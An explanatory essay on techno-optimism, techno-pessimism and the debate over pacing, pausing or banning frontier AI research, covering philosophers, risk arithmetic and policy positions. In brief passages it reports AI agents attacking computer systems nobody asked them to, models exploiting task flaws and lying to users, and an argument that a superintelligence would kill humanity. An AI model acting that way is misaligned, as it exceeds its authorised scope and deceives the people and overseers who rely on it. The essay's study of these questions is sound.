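# Techno-optimism, techno-pessimism and whether to slow AI research

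## What optimists and pessimists about technology disagree on

Techno-optimists and techno-pessimists disagree about what technology does for human life. Philosophers were optimistic at first. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Philosophy of Technology* treats Francis Bacon's 1627 fantasy *New Atlantis* as the key text of an early view that technology leads to human flourishing. Calls to slow development for the sake of survival are more recent. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) traces them from the Club of Rome's 1972 report on the limits to growth to the calls since 2023 to pause work on artificial intelligence. By late 2026, the disagreement was sharpest over AI. Open Magazine's *AI's Brake War* describes heads of leading AI companies asking for more time to make their systems safe, while President Trump warned that tighter safety rules could give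 China an advantage.

### Three questions

People who argue about technology tend to treat three separate questions as one: whether technology has been good on the whole, whether faster progress is better than slower, and whether a particular line of research should go ahead.

Someone can be optimistic about technology in general and still want to slow one part of it. For example, a woman might think technology has done far more good than harm and want faster progress in medicine and energy, but also want companies to pause the training of the most powerful AI models. These views are consistent if her reason for the pause, such as that developers cannot yet control what they build, does not apply to vaccines or solar power. Likewise, someone who thinks industrial technology has done more harm than good may still want faster fusion research, since it could undo some of the harm.

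Some people are optimistic about AI but still want to slow its development. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, one of the leading AI companies, writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, but also that companies must slow the rate at which they improve it. People who want fast progress can also support slowing down. Rao's *The Accelerationist Case for Frontier Pacing* (2026) summarizes its case as "Slow AI is smooth AI, smooth AI is fast AI".

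Some economic work separates the question of how fast technology should advance from the question of whether to restrict particular research. Trammell and Aschenbrenner argue that speeding up all technology together usually lowers the long-run risk of catastrophe. According to the abstract of their newer version, reprinted in Marginal Revolution's *Existential Risk and Growth* (2025), the growth rate with the least risk is typically above zero and may be high. But they grant that supporting vaccines while discouraging tools for engineering pathogens may reduce pandemic risk more than speeding or slowing all technology. A reader could therefore accept their case for growth and still want to hold back one kind of research. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) also treats faster science and the control of new dangers as separate objectives, and finds weak evidence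 that faster science adds much extinction risk.

### Two strengths of optimism

In *Techno-Optimism*, Danaher defines an optimist as someone who holds that the good prevails over the bad, and a techno-optimist as someone who holds that technology plays a key role in bringing this about. Improvement alone is not enough for him. If the world is bad on balance, one extra ice cream a week for everybody would make it slightly better but would not justify optimism.

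People ordinarily use "optimist" more loosely. Most would call someone an optimist if she expects technology to end poverty and halve child mortality, even if she has never tried to add up all the good and bad in the world. This looser sense is probably more useful for deciding what to do about research, because that decision is about whether to have a technology and doesn't depend on the total balance of good and evil.

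*Techno-optimism* is the view that technology plays a key part in making the good prevail over the bad, though some techno-optimists hold only the weaker view that it makes things better. *Techno-pessimism* is the view that technology, or a given kind of it, tends to make things worse or brings risks that its benefits do not justify. By this definition, someone who thinks AI will most likely go well is still a pessimist about AI if they see a one-in-ten chance that it ends civilisation and think that risk is not worth taking.

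### Terms from AI research

A *frontier model* is one of the most capable AI models of its time; OpenAI's Astra was one in the autumn of 2026. Pretraining is the slowest and most expensive stage of making one. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) explains that in this stage the model learns from a large body of data and develops its basic abilities. A slowdown of frontier research would delay the next model and leave today's in use. 80,000 Hours' *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own* points out that companies could stop building anything more powerful tomorrow and people could go on using ChatGPT exactly as they do now.

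*Compute* is the chips, data centres and electricity that companies need to train and run AI. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) divides a company's compute among serving customers, making models more capable and making them safer. These uses compete for the same chips, so a proposal to slow AI often amounts to a proposal about how to divide them.

*Alignment* means making an AI system pursue the goals its developers intend. It can fail even when nobody wants to cause harm. In the summer of 2026, a swarm of OpenAI's agents (AI models that carry out long tasks on their own) attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. Amodei fears that a more capable swarm with the same fault could have done catastrophic damage.

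*Recursive self-improvement* is the use of AI models to build more capable AI models, which then do the same. Amodei says this is starting to happen across the industry. In the full form, a model would build its successor without any human taking part in the work or understanding it. According to Portfolio's *Állami szabályozást és közös védőkorlátokat sürgetnek a vezető AI-cégek* (2026), Amodei thinks the full form does not exist yet but could soon. Many people on both sides expect the process to end in *superintelligence*, AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all mental work.

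### From accelerating to banning

Guillaume Verdon, a physicist and entrepreneur, is among those who want technology to advance fastest. He promotes effective accelerationism, a movement whose slogan is "Accelerate or die" and which wants technology to develop without regulation slowing it down, according to Adevărul's *Acceleraționismul, noua religie a modernității. Când progresul devine dogmă*.

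Trump is harder to classify. Townhall's *Trump Smashes the 'Paced' Frontier AI Race* (2026), an approving opinion column, calls him a "tech accelerationist", but the policy it praises consists of open competition, voluntary outside audits and the use of existing powers against individual companies. In practice, that policy lets the companies decide how fast research goes.

Steering, usually called *differential technological development*, means speeding up protective technologies relative to dangerous ones. In a recent version, the computer scientist Boaz Barak wants AI to monitor AI and aligned systems to stay ahead of misaligned ones. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objects in *Being Against Handoverism* that even this would need a cap on the rate of progress, and that Barak does not know a good way to set one. If Mowshowitz is right, steering alone is not quite a complete policy for AI.

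*Pacing* means slowing the growth of AI capabilities, without halting it, so that safety work can keep up. A *pause* is a temporary stop to a defined kind of research or training, and a *moratorium* is a pause that binds a whole field, by agreement or by law. Supporters of pacing and supporters of pausing treat the two as different policies, not as different degrees of the same one. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) asks for a slower pace but calls stopping or pausing "both infeasible and undesirable", because he believes that authoritarian states must not build AI first, that the benefits are great, and that companies can build it safely. A day later, Lifland (2026) replied for the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*. He argues that the best course is to pause AI research and development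 as soon as possible and then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown.

Much of this disagreement is about how long it would take to make AI safe. Amodei thinks an extra year or two spent on alignment could greatly reduce the risk. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years, and since the American lead over China is much shorter than that, a slowdown in one country probably would not be enough.

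The strongest form of slowing down is *relinquishment*, giving up a line of research for good, which a government could enforce with a ban. Mowshowitz comes close to this position. He thinks every other plan he knows of either lets AIs take charge or is at least as doomed, which leaves only not building superintelligence.

| Policy | What it asks of AI research | A holder in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
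| Accelerate | Remove the brakes and go faster | Guillaume Verdon |
| Leave alone | Let competition and existing law set the speed | Donald Trump |
| Steer | Push protective work ahead of dangerous work | Boaz Barak |
| Pace | Slow the growth of capabilities, without a halt | Amodei |
| Pause | Stop research and development for a time | Lifland |
| Ban | Never build superintelligence | Zvi Mowshowitz |

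Some people hold views from more than one camp. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, two of OpenAI's founders, defend continued competition between companies and countries as a check on concentrated power. But Portfolio also reports them as saying they would rather build no superintelligence at all than give up humanity's control over its own future.

### Hazard, state risk and step risk

Whether going slower makes anyone safer depends on how the danger builds up, and here some arithmetic helps. The *hazard* is the chance per month or year that a catastrophe happens, given that it has not happened yet. Adding up the hazard over a period gives the cumulative hazard H, and the probability of a catastrophe within the period is

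P = 1 − exp(−H).

The formula for the probability of catastrophe, P, is exponential because the catastrophe can happen only once. Let S be the probability that civilisation has survived so far, and δ the hazard. In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's account, S falls at the rate δS. A quantity that shrinks in proportion to its own size decays exponentially, so S = exp(−H), where H is the cumulative hazard, and P = 1 − S. Gan works through the case of 1 percent a month for a year. The cumulative hazard is 12 × 0.01 = 0.12, and P = 1 − exp(−0.12), about 11 percent. Adding the monthly hazards gives 12 percent, which is close enough, but the gap widens as H grows. When H is 1.386, P is 75 percent.

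*State risk* is risk that builds up the longer we stay at a given level of technology. EA Forum's *State vs. step risk*, which credits the distinction to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), gives asteroids as an example. If nobody deflects them, a strike by 2030 is more likely than a strike by 2029 because there is another year in which one could happen. *Step risk* comes from each advance to a new level, however long the advance takes. Some authors, including Trammell and Aschenbrenner, call it transition risk.

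AI plausibly carries both state risks and step risks. In Gan's account, a model already in use poses a state risk, because each month gives it more chances to act against its developers' intentions. Training a stronger model, whose properties nobody yet knows, poses a step risk.

Slowing AI development can by itself raise the probability of catastrophe, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose the state hazard is 0.5 percent a month and the steps to some higher level of capability add 0.2 to H in total. If reaching that level takes 18 months, H = 18 × 0.005 + 0.2 = 0.29, and the probability of catastrophe is about 25 percent. If it takes 30 months, the step part stays at 0.2 but the state part grows from 0.09 to 0.15, so H is 0.35 and the probability is about 30 percent.

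The extra year can reduce the overall risk if people use it for protection. If alignment research in those twelve months halves the step risk to 0.1, H is 0.25 and the probability is about 22 percent, lower than without the extra year. In this example, the delay breaks even if research cuts the step risk by 0.06, or 30 percent. The required cut would be smaller if the protection also made models already in use safer.

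The argument for slowing down depends on what happens during the delay. *Technology Speed Limits* (2026) distinguishes between using that time to learn how dangerous a technology is and using it to reduce the harm it could do. Amodei thinks that calls to pause AI made little sense in 2023, because the models were too weak for researchers to learn much about alignment from them, and that this is no longer true of today's models. He may well be right, but as Gan notes, nobody has measured how much hazard a month of safety research removes, and the comparison depends on that number.

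McAleese (2022), in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, guesses that a superintelligence built in 2022 would carry a 50 percent risk of catastrophe, and that each year of alignment research lowers this risk by about one percentage point. He weighs that reduction against the dangers that an aligned superintelligence could have removed had it come sooner. He puts the risk from asteroids, supervolcanoes and other natural threats at roughly 1 in 10,000 per century, so a year of waiting for AI adds only about 0.0001 percent. Other new technologies, such as synthetic biology, could add much more, and if they added over one percentage point for each year without superintelligence, McAleese would want AI sooner. He calls his figures very uncertain. According to *Superintelligence 27*, a commentary on Bostrom's book, Bostrom similarly judged that the risks that accumulate while the world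 waits for advanced AI are low compared with the one-time risk of the transition to it.

During a full pause, no steps happen, but the state risk from models already in use continues. The pause can also build up an *overhang*, unused compute or know-how that makes progress faster when the pause ends. A permanent halt avoids all later steps, and may be the safest course if the danger lies in those steps. But Trammell and Aschenbrenner point out that if it leaves any constant hazard above zero, H grows without limit and catastrophe eventually becomes certain.

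### What different kinds of evidence could settle

Philosophical argument can expose a confusion or show which values a position rests on. It may also show that some research is wrong to do even if the expected benefits are large, but it cannot determine how large a risk is.

Calculations that weigh deaths from delay against the risk of catastrophe show which assumptions the answer depends on. One is a moral assumption about whose lives count. A *person-affecting view* counts only effects on people who exist or will exist anyway, while an *impersonal view* also counts the value of possible future lives. Economic models of growth can similarly identify the conditions under which faster progress lowers total risk, but whether the world meets those conditions is a separate question.

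Past cases can show how often predictions of harm or benefit came true and whether scientists have ever managed to hold back a line of research, but how far they apply to AI is disputable. Trials and field observations come closest to direct measurement, since they record what AI does for the patients, pupils and workers who have it now. However, they cover only existing systems, and the dispute about how fast to develop AI is mostly about future ones.

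Surveys show what experts and the public believe, which helps in judging which policies could last but is weaker evidence about who is right. Simulations of a slowdown can estimate how much a given delay would improve safety, but only under an assumption about how productive safety research would be. The slowdowns that developers and governments have actually attempted can show whether anyone slows down when asked, and what they lose by doing so. They are a poor test of whether slowing down prevents catastrophe, because even if the risk without a slowdown were 1 percent a month, a year would pass without a catastrophe about 89 percent of the time.

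## Philosophical arguments for and against trusting technology

### Danaher's argument and five critiques of it

Danaher, who thinks a techno-optimist must believe that the good prevails over the bad, also wrote out in 2022 what such a person would have to prove. Kinch, in *This is why we should all be techne-optimists*, reprints the argument in full. In slightly simpler words, it goes:

1. If the good probably does or will prevail over the bad, and technology probably plays a key role in this, then techno-optimism is correct.
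2. The present or future facts are probably such and such (the facts premise).
3. Certain agreed values decide whether the good prevails (the value premise).
4. Judged by those values, the facts show that the good probably prevails (the evaluation premise).
5. Technology probably plays a key role in making step 4 true (the technology premise).
6. Therefore, techno-optimism is correct.

The conclusion follows from the premises, so a critic has to dispute one of them. On child mortality, for example, an optimist says that far fewer children die than two centuries ago, that children's survival matters a great deal, that gains like this outweigh whatever has become worse, and that vaccines and clean water caused much of the fall in deaths. The third claim is the hardest to defend because it requires weighing everything good and bad in the world. Claims about the future are even harder to defend.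 Jonny Thomson, who explains the paper in Freethink's *How to be a techno-optimist*, thinks people can mostly resolve disputes about what technology has done so far, but not about what it will be like in 10 or 100 years.

The values critique, one of five that Danaher discusses, is that people disagree about what a good life consists of, so the "agreed" values in the argument may not exist. *The Stories We Govern By* (2025) gives an example of this disagreement. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen sees technology as a redeeming force and the only lasting source of growth, while DAIR, a research institute critical of the AI industry, wants community needs to guide research instead of market demand or technical possibility. An optimist can reply by appealing only to goods that nearly everyone wants, such as less hunger and longer lives. This helps, but people who agree on a list of goods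 can still disagree about how much each one matters. Someone who cares a lot about animals in factory farms could accept every fact about human health and still deny that the good prevails.

The treadmill critique is that people get used to each improvement and stop experiencing it as good. Danaher replies that some goods keep their value, and Freethink lists his examples, including longer lives, less absolute poverty, fewer life-threatening illnesses and more equal opportunity. He seems right about medicine, because parents still benefit when their child survives measles, even if they take it for granted. His reply is much weaker for technologies that mostly entertain people.

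According to the sustainability critique, technological progress depends on growth, which depends on finite natural resources. Optimists answer that technology needs less and less material to do the same job. Danaher's example is the drinks can, which took 85 grams of aluminium in the 1950s and 12.75 grams by 2011. This 85 percent cut reduces total aluminium use only if the number of cans grows less than 6.7-fold. The example therefore shows that growth can become less wasteful, but not that it can go on forever.

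The irrationality critique is that techno-optimists believe more than their evidence supports, out of something like faith. This is often true, but it is often true of pessimists as well. Johanna Ahola-Launonen, who studies hopes and fears about technology, says in Aalto University's *What counts as rational in debates about technology is political* that both sides draw on reason and emotion. She thinks techno-optimism often passes for the rational position because it fits what institutions already accept, not because anyone has shown that it is better supported. If she is right, calling the other side irrational does little to settle whether to trust technology.

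Finally, the insufficiency critique is that technology can't make the good prevail by itself. A vaccine needs clinics, trained nurses and government funding to save lives. Optimists can reply that their argument only requires technology to play a key role, and that institutions can play another, but their optimism then depends on people as well as technology.

### Modest optimism and Königs's objection

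Danaher accepts that concession. He thinks nobody can defend strong techno-optimism, the view that technology will more or less guarantee that good prevails by a wide margin, because nobody can forecast future technologies and their effects well enough. He defends a modest version based on human agency. Freethink quotes him as saying that people have the power to create the right institutions for producing and selecting technologies, and that acting on that belief "in a cautious and sensible manner" makes a good outcome more likely.

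Modest techno-optimism can be partly self-fulfilling, since people who think they can solve a problem are more likely to try. But this only works where effort affects the outcome and people can correct their mistakes. Modest techno-optimism also doesn't particularly favor developing technology quickly. Institutions that select technologies must sometimes reject one or tell its developers to wait, so a modest techno-optimist could consistently support a pause in AI research.

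The philosopher Peter Königs finds much of Danaher's paper compelling but rejects its definition of optimism, because people ordinarily use the word more loosely. He thinks the definition fits single technologies even worse, since someone can be optimistic about gene editing without thinking it will tip the balance between good and evil.

Königs thinks optimism requires more than the belief that technology makes things better, because that belief ignores risk. On his account, an optimist about a technology considers the possible outcomes and their probabilities and concludes that we should prefer its arrival to the status quo. So someone who thinks a technology will probably go well can still be a pessimist about it.

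But this account leaves out timing. Königs compares having a technology with not having it, while a government can also choose to have AI later. Suppose AI carried a 2 percent risk of extinction if companies built it now and a 1 percent risk if they built it after five more years of safety work. Someone might prefer both options to having no AI at all, which would make them an optimist by Königs's definition, and still want to wait.

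### Andreessen's manifesto

Andreessen (2023) defends a much stronger optimism in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*. He argues that economic growth can only come from more people, more natural resources or better technology, and that only technology can be a lasting source, because populations in developed countries are shrinking and natural resources are limited. He also believes that "everything good is downstream of growth", and so concludes that holding back technology would hold back everything good.

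Andreessen supports this with a list of problems that technology has solved, citing the Green Revolution for starvation, electric light for darkness and vaccines for pandemics. He concludes that more technology can solve any material problem. He also cites the economist William Nordhaus's finding that innovators keep only about 2 percent of the economic value they create, while the rest goes to society. Andreessen takes this to show that innovation in a market is inherently philanthropic. But Nordhaus's figure measures how the gains are divided between innovators and everyone else. It doesn't subtract harms that prices don't reflect, so it can't show that a given innovation does more good than harm.

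Andreessen then applies the argument to AI, which he calls a "universal problem solver". He thinks it could prevent deaths from car crashes, pandemics and friendly fire in war, so "any deceleration of AI will cost lives". He calls deaths that a blocked AI could have prevented "a form of murder".

Andreessen's claim that slowing AI would lead to deaths is plausible but incomplete. If AI would save a thousand people a month, a month's delay would mean a thousand more deaths. But a delay might also prevent deaths, for example by giving developers time to fix a fault that would have helped someone build a biological weapon. Any estimate of how many people a delay would kill has to include both effects. His claim that such deaths are a form of murder is weaker. Most people see a moral difference between killing someone and being slow to build what would have saved them. If Andreessen denies that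 difference, he should also be very worried about developers whose haste gets people killed.

In *The Techno-Optimist's Fallacy*, the columnist Matthew Yglesias replies that Andreessen wrongly infers from technology's overall benefits that every new technology is good. Yglesias agrees that technology has probably done more than anything else to improve human life, but points out that fentanyl producers have become much more productive over the past decade, and that crack and cigarettes were innovations too. He also doubts Andreessen's claim that the internet solved isolation, since people don't seem to be any less lonely. He compares the prospect of superintelligence to hearing that aliens with advanced technology will land tomorrow, which would leave most people excited but also pretty scared. He gives the example of ships that could cross the Atlantic, which were a great invention but terrible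 for the people already living in the Americas.

A reader commenting on the essay defends the optimists by saying they don't believe that all progress is good, only that activists and officials are bad at deciding which progress to allow. This is a better argument than the one in the manifesto, and the history of nuclear power supports it. Yglesias himself thinks that activists in the 1970s got governments to regulate reactors so heavily that they stopped being economical, and that the air would be much cleaner today if the activists had failed. But he adds that the best amount of nuclear regulation is not zero. We can't judge from the general record of technology whether AI regulators would do more harm than good, because that depends on the regulators.

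The record of past technologies is some reason to trust new ones. If 99 out of 100 did more good than harm, the next one probably will too. But we can infer little from this about how much harm the exception could do, and people who want to slow AI are mostly worried about the worst case. The record also can't include a technology that killed everyone, because nobody would have survived to write about it, so the absence of such cases doesn't show that the risk was small.

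### Ellul and Jonas

Andreessen insists that humans will always be the masters of technology. Jacques Ellul, a French sociologist, argued the opposite in *The Technological Society*, first published in French in 1954. He writes about "technique", meaning all the methods in every area of life that people have arrived at by reason and that are the most efficient available. It includes accounting, advertising and management as well as machines.

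Ellul thinks technique escapes human choice. Once people can measure which method is most efficient, they have hardly any choice but to adopt it, because those who refuse lose to those who don't. Combining each new method with existing ones makes others possible, so technique grows without anyone planning it. Technique also causes problems, which people try to solve with more technique. Because the methods depend on each other, nobody can keep the good ones and drop the rest.

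If Ellul is right, Danaher's modest optimism is hard to defend, because the institutions that are supposed to select technologies will select for efficiency like everyone else. Ellul's account also fits the AI race quite well. Companies that say they would like to go slower keep going because they expect a rival to overtake them if they slow down, and governments reason the same way about other countries.

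Optimists often complain that activists stopped the growth of nuclear power. If they are right, this is evidence against Ellul, because it shows that people can refuse an efficient technology, at least when they have another source of energy and no rival can defeat them by using it. Ellul himself denied that he was a fatalist. He thought that people could still act freely if they first understood how little freedom technique leaves them. On this reading, he is describing a strong pressure to adopt efficient technologies, and how strong it is in a given case is an empirical question.

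In *The Imperative of Responsibility* (1979), the German-born philosopher Hans Jonas argues that when humanity's existence is at stake, people should give more weight to forecasts of doom than to forecasts of bliss. One of his reasons is that technology takes large steps very quickly, while evolution takes small ones and can make many errors without disaster. Another is that people are free to begin a technological development but often can't stop it once it has momentum. His main reason is that humanity can live without the greatest good but can't survive the greatest evil.

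Jonas does allow a leader to risk a nation's future to save it from destruction, but not to make a tolerable life better. By the same reasoning, new cures and greater wealth would not justify a risk of extinction from AI, because humanity can go on without them, but preventing extinction from another cause might. The case for taking the risk therefore depends largely on how dangerous the world would be without advanced AI. McAleese estimates the risk from natural threats at about 1 in 10,000 per century, which gives little support for such a gamble, though engineered pandemics might give more.

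A problem with Jonas's rule is that someone can invent a forecast of doom for almost anything, including vaccines. The rule needs a standard for which forecasts to take seriously, and any sensible standard will probably depend on how likely they are to come true. Jonas's concern has still been influential, and the computer scientist Bill Joy later went further and called for giving up some research.

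### The precautionary and proactionary principles

The precautionary principle is the best-known attempt to turn this kind of caution into policy. Sunstein (2003), in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, traces it to German environmental policy in the mid-1970s and reports versions of it in at least fourteen international documents. Andreessen, who lists the principle among his enemies, claims it was invented to stop civilian nuclear power, but this doesn't fit Sunstein's history very well.

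The precautionary principle has weak and strong versions. Under the weak version in the Rio Declaration of 1992, governments should not use a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures against threats of serious or irreversible damage. The Wingspread Declaration, which a group of scientists, officials and activists issued in 1998, is stronger. It calls for precaution against any threat of harm to health or the environment and puts the burden of proof on whoever proposes the activity.

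Suppose a company wants to train an AI model much larger than any before it, and nobody knows whether it would be dangerous. Under the Rio version, a government could require inexpensive safety tests without first proving that the danger is real. Under the Wingspread version, the company would have to show that the model is safe before training it. Sunstein also describes versions in between, which he takes from the legal scholar Richard Stewart. One would keep developers some distance below the capability level at which anyone has found or predicted harm. Another would let them train the model if they used the best available safeguards.

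The transhumanist philosopher Max More wanted to replace the precautionary principle. *The Proactionary Principle*, his draft based on a 2004 summit, puts the burden of proof on people who want to restrict a technology. He would consider restrictions only if the harm is both severe and reasonably likely, and would keep them in proportion to it. He complains that supporters of precaution imagine the worst that could happen if a project goes ahead, assume that nothing terrible will happen if it doesn't, and forget that restrictions can make people poorer and therefore sicker. If earlier generations had followed the precautionary principle, he says, the world would have no chlorinated water, electricity or X-rays. A revised version, *The Proactionary Principle* (2008), adds that decision makers should plan in advance to revisit each decision while correcting it is still affordable.

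More's rules work fairly well for something like a new pesticide, but they conflict when applied to AI. He wants to deal with proven threats before hypothetical ones and immediate threats before distant ones, which puts today's diseases ahead of extinction by a future AI. But he also gives priority to irreversible harms over temporary ones and prefers the measure with the highest expected value. These rules could put extinction first, even at a fairly low probability, and he doesn't explain which rules should take precedence. He also recommends learning by acting, which is good advice only when people would survive a mistake.

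### Sunstein's objection

Sunstein accepts weak versions of the precautionary principle as truisms. He objects to strong versions, which demand regulation whenever there is a possible risk, even if the evidence is speculative and the costs are high. He thinks they give no guidance, because in the cases that matter every option, including doing nothing, carries some risk. In a later article, *Au-delà du principe de précaution* (2010), he writes that the principle "bans what it simultaneously mandates".

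Strong precaution forbids both training larger AI models and pausing the research, because either might cause serious harm. Larger models might cause a catastrophe, while a pause might delay a treatment for cancer or let a less careful country take the lead. Drug regulation presents the same problem. An agency that holds back a new drug until it is certain that the drug is safe protects some patients from side effects but leaves others to die of the disease.

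Sunstein thinks people miss this because they look at only some of the risks. They feel losses more keenly than benefits they never received, they tend to trust nature more than technology, and they worry most about dangers that come easily to mind. They also neglect probabilities and the side effects of regulation. These habits could well distort opinions about AI. For example, a patient who dies because a cure came five years late is much harder to picture than a robot uprising. But explaining why people fear something doesn't show that the fear is mistaken. Sunstein himself thinks a 1 in 100,000 chance of 100,000 deaths deserves extremely serious attention, even though the expected number of deaths is just one.

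More's principle avoids the paralysis only because it lets research continue when neither side can prove its case. The Wingspread version would stop research in the same situation. Nobody can currently prove that superintelligence would be safe or that it would be disastrous, so the outcome largely depends on which side is given the burden of proof. Assigning that burden provides no evidence about whether continuing or stopping is better.

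Supporters of precaution can use Jonas's asymmetry to answer Sunstein better, by limiting the precautionary principle to disasters from which humanity could never recover. The deaths that a pause causes, although terrible, then don't count against it in the same way, so the principle can support pausing. But the paralysis returns if the pause itself adds to the risk of extinction, for example because AI would have prevented an engineered pandemic. Somebody then has to estimate both risks and compare them.

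Danaher's facts premise depends on those estimates, and his value premise depends on how much each outcome matters, but his argument can't establish either.

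## Arguments that some research should not be done

People who want to stop a line of research usually argue either that it is too dangerous or that it has the wrong aim, so that it would waste effort or make society worse even without accidents. If a company proved that its next AI model was perfectly safe, that would answer the first objection, but people who oppose building AI to replace workers would still object.

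### Joy and Kurzweil on giving up research

Bill Joy, the chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, called for limits on technology after a career spent building it. In *Why the future doesn't need us*, Joy (2000) argues that genetic engineering, robotics and nanotechnology (building machines at the scale of molecules) are unusually dangerous because their products could copy themselves. Unlike a bomb, which explodes once, an engineered virus could keep spreading long after the accident that released it. He also expected that people would soon need only knowledge to use these technologies for mass murder, not the rare materials a nuclear bomb requires, so one angry biologist might be able to start a plague.

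Joy rejects moving into space because it would leave most people behind and the danger might follow those who went. He also rejects the nanotechnologist Eric Drexler's proposal for a shield of tiny machines against dangerous replicators, because he thinks the shield could malfunction and attack the living world, as an immune system sometimes attacks the body. He concludes that the only realistic option is relinquishment, by "limiting our pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge". His model is the American decision to give up biological weapons unilaterally. In his account, the government saw that such weapons are hard to invent but easy to copy, so developing them would have made the country less safe.

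This reasoning depends on Joy's list of options being complete, and he gives little attention to measures that would let research continue but make it harder to misuse. For example, a few closely monitored companies could make DNA to order, so that nobody else would need a machine to make it.

The inventor Ray Kurzweil, whose forecasts had first alarmed Joy, agrees that the dangers are real. But in *Promise and Peril* (2000), he rejects giving up whole fields of research, because people with cancer and other diseases would lose treatments. He also thinks a ban would push the work underground, where terrorists and other irresponsible people would have a monopoly on it. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), he adds that only a totalitarian government could enforce broad relinquishment.

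Kurzweil does accept what he calls "fine-grained" relinquishment. He supports a guideline under which nanotechnologists would not build anything that can copy itself in the natural environment. He also likes a design in which a tiny machine can't copy itself without instructions from a secure central server.

Joy and Kurzweil disagree less than they first appear to. Joy never says exactly which research should stop, and he thinks rice with added vitamin A is probably a good thing if its developers take proper care. Kurzweil's argument about cures is strong against a ban on genetic engineering but weak against a ban on machines that copy themselves in the wild, because that ban would probably not deprive any cancer patient of a treatment. The strength of his argument about secret research depends on how easily the equipment can be hidden. A terrorist group could hide a small biology lab much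 more easily than a data centre with tens of thousands of chips.

### The vulnerable world hypothesis

Bostrom generalises Joy's worry in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls so far have been white, meaning beneficial, or grey, meaning somewhat harmful or mixed. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. People can't put a ball back once they have drawn it, because they can't un-invent a technology. The vulnerable world hypothesis is that the urn contains at least one black ball.

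Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that if technological development continues, people will at some point gain capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". In this condition, states can't reliably stop individuals from doing what nearly everyone condemns, and no institution can reliably make states cooperate when their security is at stake. People's motives also vary so widely that a few would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves. By devastation, Bostrom means anything at least as bad as the death of 15 percent of the world's population or a fall in world output of more than half that lasts over ten years.

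He describes four types of vulnerability:

| Type | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Individuals or small groups can easily cause mass destruction | Anyone can make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery |
| 2a | Powerful actors have strong incentives to do something devastating | A country can win a nuclear war by striking first |
| 2b | Many people each gain from doing slight damage, which adds up | Ordinary emissions warm the planet by 15 or 20°C |
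| 0 | A technology that seems worth using has a hidden, devastating risk | A physics experiment turns the Earth into strange matter |

Experts have made large errors about dangerous experiments, which is a reason to take Type 0 seriously even if it sounds far-fetched. In 1954, American scientists calculated that a hydrogen bomb test would yield about 6 megatons, and at most 8. It yielded 15, because they had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium in the bomb would not contribute.

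Bostrom thinks ordinary policing might fail against Type 1 vulnerabilities. He finds it plausible that more than one person in a million would destroy a city if they could, whatever the punishment. At one in a million, a population of 8 billion would include 8,000 such people. If the police stopped 99 percent of them, the other 80 would each still destroy a city.

Bostrom imagines a "High-tech Panopticon" in which everybody wears around their neck a device with cameras and microphones. AI analyzes the recordings and alerts an officer to anything suspicious. He estimates that monitoring everyone at $140 per person per year would cost less than 1 percent of world output. He also thinks governments might have to build the system before they needed it, since they might get only hours of warning before a disaster.

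Bostrom doesn't conclude that governments should build it. He grants that it could help despots stay in power, and he leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, though he thinks nobody should be confident that it is false. The record of past inventions can't settle this. If each of a thousand major inventions had a 1 in 1,000 chance of being a black ball, humanity would have survived them all with probability 0.999^1000, or about 37 percent, so our survival so far would not be very surprising. The next thousand inventions would still carry a 63 percent risk of including at least one black ball. But our survival so far would be even less surprising if the urn held no black balls.

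Frontier AI currently looks more like Type 2a than Type 1, because a few companies and governments have strong incentives to continue despite a risk to everyone. That makes mass surveillance less relevant. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) points out that frontier development needs thousands of expensive, specialised chips, so inspectors could monitor data centres instead of people's homes. This would no longer work if better methods let someone build a dangerous model on a few ordinary computers.

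### Yudkowsky and Soares on superintelligence

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that a superintelligence built with anything like present methods and understanding would kill everyone on Earth. Their argument goes roughly like this:

1. People can build AI that is much smarter than humans, and companies are trying to.
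2. Developers grow AI instead of designing it piece by piece, so they can't choose exactly what it will want.
3. Training an AI to succeed at difficult tasks makes it pursue goals persistently, and these will differ from the goals its developers intended.
4. For almost any such goals, a superintelligence would do better without humans, who use resources it could use and might build a rival.
5. A superintelligence would be able to kill everyone.
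6. Developers must therefore succeed on the first attempt, because nobody would survive a failure to try again.

Few people in the AI industry dispute that superintelligence is possible. MIRI's *The Problem* notes that the leading companies openly aim to build AI that can do anything a human can. Lawfare's account of the book adds that airplanes and nuclear weapons also once seemed unattainable, although physics permitted them.

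The claim that developers grow AI is also largely right. Scher and colleagues, who also work at MIRI, explain that an automated process sets the billions of numbers that determine a model's behaviour, and that nobody can adjust those numbers by hand to give the model a particular goal. Yudkowsky and Soares compare training with evolution, which gave people a taste for sugar because sugar supplies energy. People then invented sweeteners that supply almost none.

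Scher and colleagues cite current models that exploit flaws in their tasks and lie to users, despite their developers' best efforts, as evidence that intended and actual goals differ. This shows that alignment is unsolved, but not that a superintelligence would have no use for people. A model that learned from human writing and from training in helpfulness might care about people imperfectly, which could be bad without being fatal. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) criticise the book for its lack of evidence. They have an interest in the answer because they work at Mechanize, a company that aims to automate work, but their criticism is fair for the claim that nearly all likely goals would be deadly.

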